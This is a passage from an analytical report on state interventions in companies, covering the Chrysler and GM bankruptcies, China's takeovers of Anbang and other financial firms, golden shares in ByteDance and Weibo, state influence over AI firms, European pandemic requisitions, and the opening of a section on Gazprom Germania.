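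5. The $2 billion went to the secured lenders, whose loans were backed by Chrysler's assets. Chrysler owed them $6.9 billion, so they recovered about 29 cents on the dollar. The remaining debts and unwanted contracts stayed with the old company, which had little left to pay anyone.

GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1 and completed a similar sale in July, with about $30 billion more from the Treasury. The US government was already a major secured lender to GM, so the new company could pay for most of the assets with a credit bid, which meant canceling debts that GM owed the government.

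The old shareholders of both companies lost their entire stakes, whereas AIG's shareholders had kept about a fifth of their company. Chrysler's two owners, the private equity firm Cerberus and the German carmaker Daimler, gave up their shares, and Daimler agreed to pay $600 million into Chrysler's pension funds.

| Owner | New GM (%) | New Chrysler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | 60.8 | 8 |
| Canada and Ontario | 11.7 | 2 |
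| Union retirees' health trust | 17.5 | 55 |
| Old GM's creditors | 10 | – |
| Fiat | – | 20, plus 15 if it met targets |

The health trust paid medical costs for retired members of the United Auto Workers (UAW). Both carmakers had promised it billions in cash that they could no longer afford, and the trust accepted shares instead of much of the money.

### The Indiana pension funds

Three Indiana state funds, including the pension funds for teachers and state police, held about $42 million of Chrysler's secured debt. They objected that the sale was in effect a reorganization, carried out without the vote and other protections that creditors get in a normal plan. Secured lenders are normally paid before unsecured creditors. The Indiana Pensioners (2009), as the funds called themselves, complained to the Supreme Court that unsecured creditors had received more than $20 billion in cash, notes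 and shares, while secured lenders got only what a liquidation would have paid.

The bankruptcy judge, Arthur Gonzalez, found that the lenders had received everything Chrysler's own assets were worth. An expert had estimated that an immediate liquidation would raise at most $800 million. The shares in the new company had value only because of government loans, Fiat's technology and new management, none of which had belonged to the old company. Chrysler's factories were idle and the business was losing almost $100 million in value a day, so the judge saw no time for a slower process.

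His reasoning is convincing about the lenders' losses, since anyone who thought the assets were worth more than $2 billion could have bid for them. It is less reassuring about who gained. A private buyer might also have given the UAW trust a stake, because it would have needed the union's members to build cars, and the union agreed not to strike for six years. But a private buyer would have been spending its own money, with no political reason to be generous.

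The funds also argued that the government had bullied the larger lenders into accepting. Under the loan contracts, lenders holding most of the debt could consent for all of them. The Second Circuit found no evidence of coercion in the record and affirmed the sale on June 5. It called the use of TARP money for a carmaker a "consequential and vexed issue" but declined to decide it. It held that the funds had no standing to sue over TARP because they would have received no more in a liquidation and so had suffered no injury.

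The Supreme Court briefly delayed the sale, then let it close on June 10. When the funds asked the justices to review the case, the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* relied on a rule that courts may not undo a completed bankruptcy sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. In December the Supreme Court set aside the Second Circuit's judgment and ordered that court to dismiss the appeal as moot, which it did in *In Re Chrysler, LLC* (2010). The Second Circuit's earlier ruling lost its force as a precedent, but the funds got no more than their share of the $2 billion. As with the Montgomery Ward seizures, the government had finished acting before the courts settled whether it had the power to do so.

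### Can a rescue condition be a taking?

The auto team also believed both carmakers had too many dealers. GM had proposed closing about 300 dealerships a year, partly by paying owners to leave. After the team rejected its plan, GM chose 1,454 to close by 2010. Chrysler rejected 789 franchise agreements in its bankruptcy. State laws made these agreements hard to end, but bankruptcy law let the companies end them without the dealers' consent.

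Dealers sued the government for just compensation, saying it had forced the closures by making them a condition of the rescue. In *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, refused the government's request to dismiss the case before trial. The court assumed for the moment that the dealers' account was true and held that a government can be liable for a taking when it uses money to make one company destroy another's property.

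The judges said the franchise agreements were property. When the dealers signed them, they knew that a bankrupt carmaker could cancel the agreements, but not that the government might demand it. The dealers would have to prove that officials had coerced the carmakers, not just persuaded them. In an earlier case, Congress had offered grants to states that banned cigarette sales to minors. California responded with a law that restricted vending machines, and an operator lost valuable contracts. The judges there held that California had made its own choice.

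For the carmakers, the court considered it relevant whether the government had insisted on the closures, whether they would have happened anyway, whether the loans were essential to the companies, and whether the government had helped cause the companies' difficulties. Even coercion might not be enough, particularly if officials had only wanted to ensure repayment, as a private lender would.

The dealers also had to show that their franchises would have been worth something if the government had provided no money. This requirement was hard to reconcile with their argument that the government had coerced the carmakers. The more the carmakers needed the loans to survive, the harder the government's offer was to refuse, but the less likely it was that the franchises would have had any value without a rescue.

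Nine Chrysler dealers went to trial in 2019 and argued that Chrysler had not needed the money. In the Court of Federal Claims' *Colonial Chevrolet Co., Inc. et al v. USA* (2019), the judge heard 36 witnesses and disagreed. She found that without the money Chrysler would have had to liquidate and cancel every franchise, because no other buyer was willing and able to take it over. She also found no coercion, because Chrysler had been reducing its dealer network for years and chose which dealers to drop, and the government had offered $750 million toward winding down if Chrysler preferred to go into bankruptcy on its own.

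The Federal Circuit's *Taylor & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (2020) upheld the result because the dealers had not proved their franchises would have had value, and it did not rule on coercion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021. By then or soon afterward, only three GM dealers were still pursuing their claims. They argued instead that the government had taken over their contracts directly. In March 2025 the Court of Federal Claims' *Colonial Chevrolet Co., Inc., et al. v. The United States* (2025) dismissed their suit because GM had ended the contracts and nobody had taken them over.

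These rulings are somewhat favorable to the government, but the 2014 decision still allows a claim in principle. As in the AIG case, the choice of comparison can be criticized, because the dealers objected only to one condition of the rescue and would probably have kept their franchises if the government had lent the money without that condition.

### A reluctant shareholder

In June 2009 the Obama administration published rules for its shareholdings. It would set conditions before investing, then stay out of the companies' daily business. It would vote only on major matters, such as the choice of directors or a merger, put no government employees on boards, and sell its shares as soon as practical. The rules were consistent with officials' removal of a chief executive in March, but would have barred them from choosing a factory site in July.

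Members of Congress had made no such promise. In June, Barney Frank, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, persuaded GM to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. In December, Congress gave the closed dealerships the right to seek reinstatement through arbitration, which reopened a main decision of both restructurings.

The Panel, which Congress had set up to oversee TARP, wanted the Treasury to consider moving its shares into an independent trust to protect them from political pressure, but the Treasury kept them. The Panel also urged the Treasury to use its position as a shareholder to improve financial disclosure and tie executives' pay to long-term success. Doing both fully would have been hard, since independent trustees might not share the government's priorities.

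### Money and jobs

The Treasury sold its remaining interest in Chrysler to Fiat in July 2011 and its last GM shares in December 2013. It recovered about $39 billion of the roughly $49.5 billion it had put into GM, and about $11.2 billion of the $12.5 billion it had put into Chrysler. The combined loss of almost $12 billion was much smaller than many people had expected. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that taxpayers would lose $40 billion on the whole industry, according to Auto Remarketing's *Congressional Panel*.

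Whether the rescue was worth the money depends largely on how many jobs it saved. The Bush administration estimated that about 1.1 million people would lose their jobs if the carmakers failed, including workers at suppliers and dealers. The auto industry employed only about 880,000 people in 2008, by the Panel's count, so the estimate assumed that the damage would spread well beyond GM and Chrysler. The rescue cost taxpayers roughly $11,000 per job if the estimate was right, but nearly $120,000 per job if only 100,000 jobs were at stake.

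The Center for Automotive Research (2010) cites an estimate that the rescue would improve public finances by $32.3 billion over 2009 and 2010, through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. That would more than cover the loss, but the estimate compares the rescue with a worst case. Even against that worst case, the estimated benefit shrank quickly, from $65.3 billion of lost personal income prevented in 2009 to only $16.5 billion in 2010.

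Critics doubt that the worst case would have happened without the rescue. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved the companies, perhaps with less intrusive government help. The trial evidence from 2019 weighs heavily against this for Chrysler, which had searched for a partner since 2007 and found only Fiat, which would not supply the money Chrysler needed. GM had stronger brands and more to sell, but no trial examined whether private lenders would have financed its bankruptcy during a credit crisis. The critics have a stronger case against the terms of the rescue than against the loans. The government could have financed both bankruptcies without choosing GM's chief executive or pressing for faster dealership closures, though it might then have recovered less of its money.

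## Chinese state takeovers and special management shares, 2016–2026

China took over the insurer Anbang in 2018 and still owned its successor in 2026. The US government, by contrast, sold its last GM shares less than five years after the carmaker's bankruptcy. Anbang was the first of eleven private financial companies that Chinese regulators took over between 2018 and 2020. Around the same time, state funds began buying stakes of about 1 percent in internet companies' subsidiaries, which gave the funds seats on the boards.

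### Anbang

Wu Xiaohui founded Anbang in 2004 to sell car insurance. The company grew very fast from 2014 by selling life insurance policies that doubled as high-return investments. It then borrowed against the proceeds to buy companies and hotels abroad, including the Waldorf Astoria in New York. By 2018 it was China's third-largest insurer.

On February 23, 2018, the insurance regulator took control of Anbang for a year. Prosecutors had already charged Wu with fundraising fraud and abuse of his position. Caixin's *Anbang Taken Over by Insurance Regulator* (2018) reports that a 31-person working group took over the powers of the shareholders and both of the company's boards. Anbang still had to pay its debts, and the regulator promised that it would remain a private company.

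*The Insurance Law of the People's Republic of China* (2009) allows the regulator to take over an insurer that is seriously insolvent, or that has broken the law in a way that harms the public and may endanger its solvency. The regulator makes this decision itself and can keep control for up to two years. It can also have border officials stop the responsible managers from leaving the country. The articles on takeovers do not mention compensation.

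In April 2018 the regulator revoked its approval of money that some shareholders had put into Anbang, saying they had raised funds illegally and forged documents. *CISF gives Anbang capital injection* (Li, 2018) reports that a state insurance bailout fund invested 60.8 billion yuan ($9.7 billion) at the same time, bringing the company's registered capital to 61.9 billion yuan. The fund therefore owned 98.23 percent of Anbang. *Anbang Fully Under State Ownership (at Least for Now)* (The Diplomat, 2018) reports that only two of the 39 companies that had owned Anbang kept their shares, both of them state-owned. Journalists had traced the other 37 to shell companies connected to Wu or his relatives.

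The law also let the regulator order shareholders who had harmed an insurer to transfer their shares in it. A transfer requires a buyer and normally a price, but the regulator needed neither because it canceled the earlier investments instead.

Anbang's owners might have received nothing under British rules either. Caixin's *In Depth* (2020) reports that the company's debts exceeded its assets by 82.8 billion yuan at the end of June 2018. It also reports that Wu spent 40 million yuan of Anbang's money renting offices and hiring people so that sham shareholders would look real to inspectors. The insolvency figure came from unnamed people familiar with the case, whereas Northern Rock's shareholders could read an independent valuer's calculations and challenge them in court.

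On May 10 a Shanghai court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison and confiscated property worth 10.5 billion yuan. The state's ownership of Anbang began the next day. Wu appealed, but it was hard for him to contest the takeover from custody.

### Selling what was left of Anbang

In 2019 the bailout fund and the two remaining shareholders set up Dajia Insurance Group, which took over Anbang's main insurance businesses and more than 700 billion yuan of its policies. Anbang kept almost 800 billion yuan of policies to pay off as they came due, and decided in September 2020 to liquidate.

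The regulator ended the takeover on February 22, 2020, when the two-year limit expired, and again said that Dajia would be private. But the fund could not find a buyer. In July 2021 the fund offered its whole stake at auction for 33.38 billion yuan, according to Insurance Journal (2021). That was more than the 20 billion yuan it had put into Dajia, but only about 55 percent of what it had put into Anbang. In January 2026, Caixin's *Dajia Insurance Property Unit Posts Profit Jump Amid Sector Recovery* (2026) still described Dajia as state-owned.

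Dajia has had more success selling Anbang's assets separately. By July 2025 it had sold the last of the foreign financial companies, two South Korean insurers and a Belgian bank. The hotels have taken longer. In 2020 Caixin reported the sale of a group of American luxury hotels for about $5.8 billion, but Dajia evidently kept at least one of them. In November 2026 it was negotiating to sell the InterContinental in Chicago for just over $150 million, a price per room almost 70 percent below the peak, according to 金融界's *大家保险拟逾1.5亿美元出售芝加哥洲际酒店 单房作价较峰值缩水近七成* (2026).

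### Baoshang Bank

In May 2019 the central bank and the banking regulator took over Baoshang Bank, a regional lender in Inner Mongolia, and had the state-owned China Construction Bank run it. Baoshang had links to Tomorrow Group, a conglomerate owned by the financier Xiao Jianhua. According to Caixin's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020), more than half of the bank's 556 billion yuan of assets at the end of 2017 were bad loans. The bank had also raised at least 150 billion yuan for its controlling shareholder's needs.

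Regulators guaranteed all personal savings, as well as corporate deposits and debts to other banks of up to 50 million yuan. Larger creditors had to negotiate, and recovered on average about 90 percent of what they were owed. The central bank said they would have recovered less than 60 percent on average without public money.

These losses affected few creditors but worried many others. Feng reports in *China debt* that the central bank had to guarantee short-term debt issued by another lender, Bank of Jinzhou. A government that makes large creditors share the losses at one bank may therefore end up supporting other banks.

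Regulators split Baoshang much as Britain had split Bradford & Bingley, moving its business in Inner Mongolia to a new bank and its other branches to an existing one. They then let the old bank go bankrupt. CGTN's *China allows first commercial bank to go bankrupt* (2020) reports that the central bank said the original shareholders' equity and unsecured claims would go into the liquidation. Even ordinary creditors would have lost over 40 percent without public help, so the shares were almost certainly worthless.

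### The Tomorrow companies

On July 17, 2020, regulators took over nine more companies linked to Tomorrow: four insurers, two trust companies, two securities firms and a futures broker. The insurers had more than 800 billion yuan of assets, and the trust companies managed another 468 billion. As with Anbang, the takeover did not change what the companies owed.

The securities regulator said the three companies it took over had concealed who controlled them or how much those people owned, according to China Banking News' *China’s Financial Authorities Take over Nine Insurers, Trust Companies and Brokers*. The insurers had business and debt problems of varying severity. Caixin's *China Seizes Billion-Dollar Financial Firms Controlled by Mysterious Tycoon* (2020) reports that profits at the largest, Huaxia Life, fell more than 77 percent in 2019, and that Tianan Life lost 2.5 billion yuan. Regulators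 appointed other financial companies, including a competing property insurer, to oversee daily operations.

Tomorrow Group (2020) promised to cooperate but publicly questioned the grounds for the takeover. It said it had avoided any default without government money and had spent 300 billion yuan of its own funds paying off the debts of one of the insurers. A company can pay its debts on time and still be insolvent, and Tomorrow had an obvious interest in presenting the companies as healthy. But the regulators had not published enough about the companies' finances to disprove Tomorrow's account.

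A year later the regulators extended the takeovers for another year, saying they had identified the main risks and made progress in valuing the companies' assets. Xiao had been under investigation since January 2017, but Caixin's *China Extends Takeover of Nine Tomorrow Holding Units* (2021) notes that the authorities had still not disclosed the details.

### Special management shares

Anbang and Baoshang needed billions of yuan from the state, whereas a special management share costs very little and leaves the founders in charge. The United States took a similar "golden share" in US Steel in 2025.

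A 2013 media reform agenda proposed special management shares as a way for the state to sell its majority stakes in media companies without losing control of them. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, ordered all online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*. The order gave the state a way to take stakes in private internet companies.

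The best-documented case is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In April 2021 a state-owned company called WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, for 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main Chinese unit. At that price the whole unit would be worth only about $31 million, so this was clearly not an ordinary investment. According to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021), which used a database of corporate records, the buyer belonged to three state bodies:

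- a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration
- the national broadcaster, China Media Group
- the Beijing city government's investment arm

The purchase gave the state one of the three seats on the unit's board. The state appointed Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had led the Cyberspace Administration's supervision of online commentary, according to a Financial Times report republished by the NZ Herald. The other two directors can outvote Wu on ordinary decisions, but he comes from the agency that regulates their apps, so his views probably carry more weight than a single vote.

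The state's stake is in ByteDance's Chinese unit, which runs its domestic apps. This gives the state a say in that unit but no formal vote in the parent company, which foreign investors partly own.

The social media company Weibo disclosed a similar deal in a filing with American regulators. NDTV reports that another state company, WangTouTongDa, invested in one of Weibo's units in April 2020 and could appoint one of the unit's three directors. The state also took 1 percent of the main Chinese unit of Kuaishou, a competitor of ByteDance, through Beijing's radio and television station. The Financial Times reported that the state was moving to take such shares in units of Alibaba and Tencent as well.

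### Control or protection?

There is a strong case that these shares are a form of political control. The regulator's fund buys them at a token price, the companies carry news or entertainment, and the ByteDance director came from the agency that oversees online speech. Datenna's *China's crackdown on Big Tech* links Weibo's share to strict content rules in 2021. It says the rules came before the investment, but Weibo's own filing dates the investment to April 2020.

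Companies may also benefit. A business that carries online news in China needs official permission, and a regulator with a board seat may warn it earlier about new rules. A founder might reasonably prefer this arrangement to a larger state stake or an unexpected ban.

But the state has very little financial incentive to protect ByteDance, because it invested only 2 million yuan. The two views are still compatible, since permission to operate is valuable partly because the state can revoke it.

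The effect of the shares themselves is hard to isolate. The state tends to choose large platforms that it would watch closely anyway, so comparing them with companies that have no state shareholder would exaggerate the effect. Such platforms also have other links to the state. Sayari (2026) identifies ByteDance's editor-in-chief, Zhang Fuping, as secretary of the company's Communist Party committee. If ByteDance removes a video, an outsider cannot know whether Wu, the party committee or a phone call from the regulator prompted the removal.

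Company registries list owners, their percentage stakes and directors, but not what happens at board meetings. They can also be out of date. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance agreed to the stake in late 2019, more than a year before the registry recorded it.

### State influence over AI companies

The Chinese state has also become a large investor in technology. State-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital in the country's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 percent a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion for the AI developer DeepSeek in 2026. DeepSeek's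 founder, Liang Wenfeng, was expected to keep control. State investment does not necessarily come with a special management share, but it gives companies that rely on it a reason to listen to the state.

The government has also tried to undo a foreign takeover. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025. It then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency ordered Meta to reverse the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

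*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June 2026. In August Manus announced that it would operate independently and delete user data created after December 29, 2025. China never took ownership of Manus, but it stopped Meta from owning it, even after the company had left China. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta and Manus complied because Chinese law required it or because they feared other measures. China had used trade to apply pressure in 2025, when it restricted chip exports after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia.

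New rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) describes them as a way to safeguard national interests.

Since early 2026, the government has also required leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the rule to more founders and executives and, in some cases, to their spouses and children. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, notes that the rule is not a complete travel ban and that it is unclear whether it covers every restricted expert's family. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and officials seem to inform people individually, so nobody outside the government knows how many people are affected.

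Published rules give the government a firmer legal basis for some of these limits. Since September 15, 2026, it can stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules and might endanger China's industrial or technological security. The insurance law lets regulators ask for exit bans when an insurer is in serious trouble, whereas the state can restrict an AI company's staff even when the company is thriving.

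Limits on employees' travel may give a state more control over an AI developer than a board seat would, because much of the company's expertise is in its employees' heads. Engineers at an American company under a Defense Production Act order could still quit. Chinese engineers may be able to quit too, but they could not easily take their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

The policy could also backfire. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's report, says ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Those who leave before they are important enough to need permission would never work for the companies the government is trying to protect.

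## Requisition of hospitals, masks and factories in Europe, 2020

In 2020, while Chinese regulators were taking over whole companies, European governments ran short of masks, ventilators and hospital beds for Covid-19 patients. Spain, Italy and France requisitioned particular goods, premises and services. Ireland and England rented private hospitals by agreement. Owners kept their companies, but some in Spain waited years to learn whether the state would pay them.

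### Three ways to set the price

| | Who could give the order | What it covered | What the owner was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Ministers of health, defense, the interior and transport | Any goods; the health minister could also occupy factories and hospitals | Not stated in the decree |
| Italy | The head of civil protection; prefects for hotels | Medical equipment and other goods; hotels | A fixed formula based on market value |
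| France | The prime minister | Masks | Costs and normal returns, without lost profit |

France acted first. In the Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé's *Décret no 2020-190 du 3 mars 2020* (2020), the prime minister used existing powers in the public health code to requisition masks until May 31. The decree covered all stocks of FFP2 masks, which filter the air the wearer breathes in, and surgical masks held by manufacturers and distributors. It also covered new French production. French requisition law entitles owners to their necessary costs and a normal return on capital, but not to the profit they could have made by selling freely.

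Spain declared a state of alarm on March 14. *Real Decreto 463/2020, de 14 de marzo*, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2020), let four ministers temporarily requisition goods and compel people to work, without prior administrative procedure. The health minister could also occupy factories and workshops. A day later, *Orden SND/232/2020, de 15 de marzo* (BOE, 2020) put private hospitals and their staff at the disposal of Spain's regions, which run the public health service, while the regions' own staff and facilities were not enough. The health ministry later added private diagnostic laboratories that were not already working for the public system (BOE, 2020).

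Italy set compensation by law in article 6 of Decree-Law 18/2020, of March 17. Owners whose goods the state kept received their full market value on December 31, 2019, regardless of later price changes. If the state only borrowed the goods, it paid one-sixtieth of that value per month. Prefects, who represent the central government in the provinces, could requisition hotels to house people in quarantine, for 0.42 percent of the building's market value per month. ANCE's *Requisizione immobili* (2020), a note from the builders' association, explained that the owner of a requisitioned building lost only its use for a time and was entitled to fair compensation.

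The owner of a ventilator worth €18,000 at the end of 2019 would therefore receive €300 a month, and the owner of a hotel worth €10 million would receive €42,000 a month, or about 5 percent a year. The state had to offer the money when it took the property, which spared owners a long argument about value. The hotel rate may have been attractive to owners while there were no tourists.

The 2019 date kept owners from profiting from the shortage, but it meant losses for anyone who had bought stock after prices rose. An importer who paid 50 cents in March for a mask that had sold for 10 cents in December would have recovered a fifth of the cost.

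The same decree required private health facilities to provide staff, premises and equipment. *Cura Italia*, from the local news site SiracusaOggi, put the cost at €340 million.

### The warehouse in Castile and León

Spanish police began seizing medical supplies within days of the decree. In one early case, the Civil Guard, a national police force, took about 150,000 masks from a factory in the province of Jaén. Another seizure, from a company's warehouse in the region of Castile and León, produced the leading court ruling on what the state owes in such cases.

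The central government's delegate in the region approved that seizure on March 25, 2020, after the police had carried it out. The state would keep single-use items and return the rest when the region's health authorities no longer needed them. The delegate accepted that the owner had a right to compensation.

The company claimed its money that May. The government's lawyers did not deny that the company was owed money, but argued that the region should pay because it had used the goods and saved the cost of finding its own. In February 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the central government to pay (Iglesias Sevillano 2025, *Jurisdicción contencioso-administrativa y responsabilidad patrimonial*). The court relied on article 120 of the Expropriation Act of 1954, which covers property that authorities take without the usual formalities in an epidemic or other disaster. It added value-added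 tax and the 5 percent premium that Spanish law gives owners who lose property against their will.

Economist & Jurist's *Primera sentencia que condena a la Administración* reported an award of about €150,000, apparently in this case, and called it the first of its kind. The company had waited almost five years for money that nobody seriously disputed it was owed. It might have received less under Italy's formula, but without the wait.

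Businesses that the state had closed did much worse. On October 31, 2023, Spain's Supreme Court rejected the first claim for losses caused by the pandemic measures, according to *El Tribunal Supremo restringe la responsabilidad del Estado legislador por los daños* (Lozano Cutanda, 2023). It later rejected claims from shops, nightclubs, airlines and bus companies. One group of companies sought €118 million for suspended business, lost in April 2024 and took its complaint to the European Court of Human Rights (Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes, 2025). The Spanish judges distinguished between seizing a business and closing it, much as American judges did when they awarded compensation to the owner of a seized coal mine but not to the owners of gold mines ordered to close.

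### Hospitals kept waiting

Private hospitals fell between these two groups. Regions could use their beds and staff, but some hospitals mainly lost money by keeping them ready.

*La responsabilidad del Estado por la puesta a disposición de bienes privados* (Busto Lago, 2024) reports that on March 15, 2020, Galicia's regional health service issued an instruction on postponing scheduled operations. The service emailed the instruction to private hospitals, told them that it applied to them too, and said the service would telephone each one to check. National rules then required hospitals to stay open and, by Busto Lago's account, prevented them from furloughing staff. A hospital could lose most of its income and still have to pay all its employees, even if the region sent it no patients.

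One Galician hospital sued the regional health service, but a court in Santiago de Compostela dismissed the claim in November 2022. The court found that the instruction had not seized anything or stopped the hospital from working normally, and that the pandemic would have disrupted its business anyway. It also found that the hospital had not proved that the region took over its staff or equipment. Even if the region had done so, the court said, it would only have been following national rules, so the hospital was suing the wrong authority.

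Lawyers for the central government had a different defense. The Constitutional Court gives a decree declaring a state of alarm the force of a law, and Spanish legislation allows compensation for losses caused by a law only if that law provides for it, which this decree did not. If courts accepted both defenses, a hospital would have nobody to sue.

Busto Lago answers that the 1981 law on states of alarm and article 120 both entitle people who suffer direct losses from emergency measures to compensation. He also denies that the hospitals were free to carry on. The government could punish disobedience and call in the armed forces, and a hospital on standby had to cancel appointments and rearrange its wards before the first patient arrived. The legal service of the Madrid region took a similar view in June 2020, writing that an authority can occupy a building by claiming a general right to dispose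 of it, even without using it directly.

Busto Lago refers in the article to a private hospital as his client, so he is not a neutral observer. But his argument about standby costs is good, because spare beds are valuable in an epidemic even if they stay empty. The 2025 ruling mainly helps hospitals whose wards or equipment a region actually used. The others would still have to show how much of their loss came from the order and how much from patients who stayed away out of fear.

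Castile and León also took control of private hospitals and ended that control in May 2020 with the Consejería de Sanidad's *Orden SAN/410/2020* (2020).

### Renting hospitals in Ireland and England

Spain's regions could have bought hospital services instead of requisitioning hospitals. Busto Lago points out that emergency rules adopted in March 2020 let them sign contracts without following the normal procedure or even having a budget for the purpose.

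Ireland and England made agreements to use private hospitals. At the end of March, the Irish health service agreed to use the country's private hospitals for three months, which gave it more than 2,000 extra beds. It would cover the hospitals' operating costs, estimated at €115 million a month, but pay them no profit. Many of the beds stayed empty because the first wave was smaller than officials had feared. A dispute with doctors who worked only in private practice also slowed use of the beds. The government let the deal end on June 30.

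The National Health Service in England booked almost 8,000 beds and about 20,000 staff, also at cost. The Centre for Health and the Public Interest, a British think tank, reported in 2021 that the arrangement was believed to cost £400 million a month. That is about £50,000 per bed a month, though the price included operating theaters and staff. The think tank found that between March 2020 and March 2021, private hospitals treated no Covid patients on 39 percent of days. They provided about 3,000 of the 3.6 million days that Covid patients spent in hospital beds, or less than 0.1 percent.

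These figures make the deal look worse than it was. The health service also wanted somewhere safe to treat cancer and other urgent cases while its own hospitals filled up, and a count of Covid patients leaves them out. But the health service had agreed to pay for the capacity whether or not it used it. Under the Spanish system, the public paid less at first because the hospitals bore the cost of waiting, and some may never recover it.

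### Masks at the border

Requisition in one country could take supplies that another country had already bought. In March 2020 French authorities held millions of masks that Mölnlycke, a Swedish company, kept at its distribution center in Lyon, including masks for customers in Italy and Spain. France released them after Sweden protested. Germany banned most exports of protective equipment on March 4, even to other EU members.

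The European Commission pressed governments to lift these barriers. In mid-March it required authorization to export protective equipment from the EU, so that members could trade with one another without worrying that the goods would leave the EU. Germany and France then relaxed their restrictions, but the rule also made it harder for the EU's poorer neighbors to buy masks. The Commission also organized joint purchases and a common stockpile.

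Requisition also discouraged imports, because a French company that ordered masks abroad in early March had reason to fear that the state would take them on arrival. On March 20 the government limited the automatic requisition of surgical masks to those already in France or made there, according to *Décret n° 2020-281 du 20 mars 2020* (2020), as reproduced by AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. The state could still take imports, but it needed a separate order. The employers' group MEDEF Lyon-Rhône explained in *Masques chirurgicaux et masques de protection respiratoire* (2020) that companies could now import masks for their own workers. Only imports above 5 million masks in three months had to be declared and risked requisition.

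This change is the best evidence that requisition was driving away supply, because the government gave up part of the power after less than three weeks. It does not show how many masks France lost in the meantime.

Low fixed prices can have the same effect. In late April Italy capped the retail price of a surgical mask at 50 cents before tax. Pharmacies that had paid more for their stock complained, and many ran short until the government arranged to compensate them. Busto Lago argues that people will make and import fewer emergency goods if they expect to receive less than the market price. Owners who expect a requisition also have a reason to hide their stock or sell it quickly. Such hoarding is hard to measure because hoarders do not report it.

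### More masks, or the same masks elsewhere?

Like an American priority rating, requisition can move scarce goods to where they are needed most, but it does not immediately add to the supply. A country short of masks overall needs to make or import more.

France could not have solved its shortage by requisition alone. Before the crisis, its factories made about 3.3 million masks a week, about a seventh of the roughly 24 million its health workers were using each week by late March. The health minister said on March 21 that France had ordered more than 250 million masks, mostly from abroad, enough for about ten weeks. The Tribunal administratif de La Réunion heard a similar argument about supply, that nobody on that French island could make surgical masks for the authorities to requisition.

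Production rose, but governments were also placing large orders and subsidizing manufacturers. Italy set aside €50 million in cheap loans and grants for makers of medical devices and protective equipment, SiracusaOggi reported. High prices gave companies another reason to expand. The French requisition of future output guaranteed manufacturers a buyer, which may also have helped a little if they trusted the state to pay.

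Requisitioning private hospitals did give Covid patients more beds, because these hospitals had staff and equipment that public hospitals could not otherwise use. But much of this capacity came from postponing other patients' operations.

The evidence is too weak to put a number on any of these effects, because the three countries used requisition, price caps, subsidies and foreign purchases within weeks of one another and the epidemic hit them at different times. The French mask figures are good evidence that requisition could not have been the main source of supply, but they do not show that it was useless.

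### The EU's emergency powers since 2020

Spain's second state of alarm, in October 2020, left out the first one's power to take over private facilities. *La indemnización de los daños causados por las medidas de intervención* (Durán Vicente, 2021) argues that this changed little, because the first decree had only adapted a power that already existed in ordinary health law.

The EU has since given itself powers over emergency supplies, in three main laws:

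- **Medical supplies (2022).** In a declared health emergency, member governments acting together can let the Commission buy medicines and equipment for them and monitor stocks and production.
- **Computer chips (2023).** In a declared chip crisis, the Commission can order certain factories to fill priority orders. These are mainly plants that have accepted this duty in return for public money or special legal status.
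- **Other critical goods (2024).** The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets the Commission ask companies to put crisis orders first.

Under the 2024 law, a company can refuse a crisis order. If it accepts, the order takes precedence over its other contracts, and its other customers cannot sue it for the delay. The Defense Production Act gives American suppliers similar protection but normally requires them to accept the order.

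None of the three laws lets the Commission seize a factory or take a company's stock. National governments keep those powers, so an owner's compensation in the next emergency will still depend mostly on the country where the goods are.

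## State control of foreign-owned strategic firms in Europe, 2022–2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, companies controlled by the Russian state owned important parts of Germany's gas and oil business. Germany took over the management of two of these businesses while their owners kept the shares. In 2025 the Netherlands intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia and Britain in British Steel, both of which had Chinese owners. Each government wanted to keep a business running in its own country and did not trust the owner to do it.

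### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania traded gas and ran storage sites. At the end of March 2022, the Russian gas company Gazprom gave it up in an obscure transaction involving the Russian firm Palmary. The German economy ministry (BMWK 2022) said it was unclear who was behind the buyer, which had ordered Gazprom Germania's liquidation without waiting for the ministry to approve the purchase.

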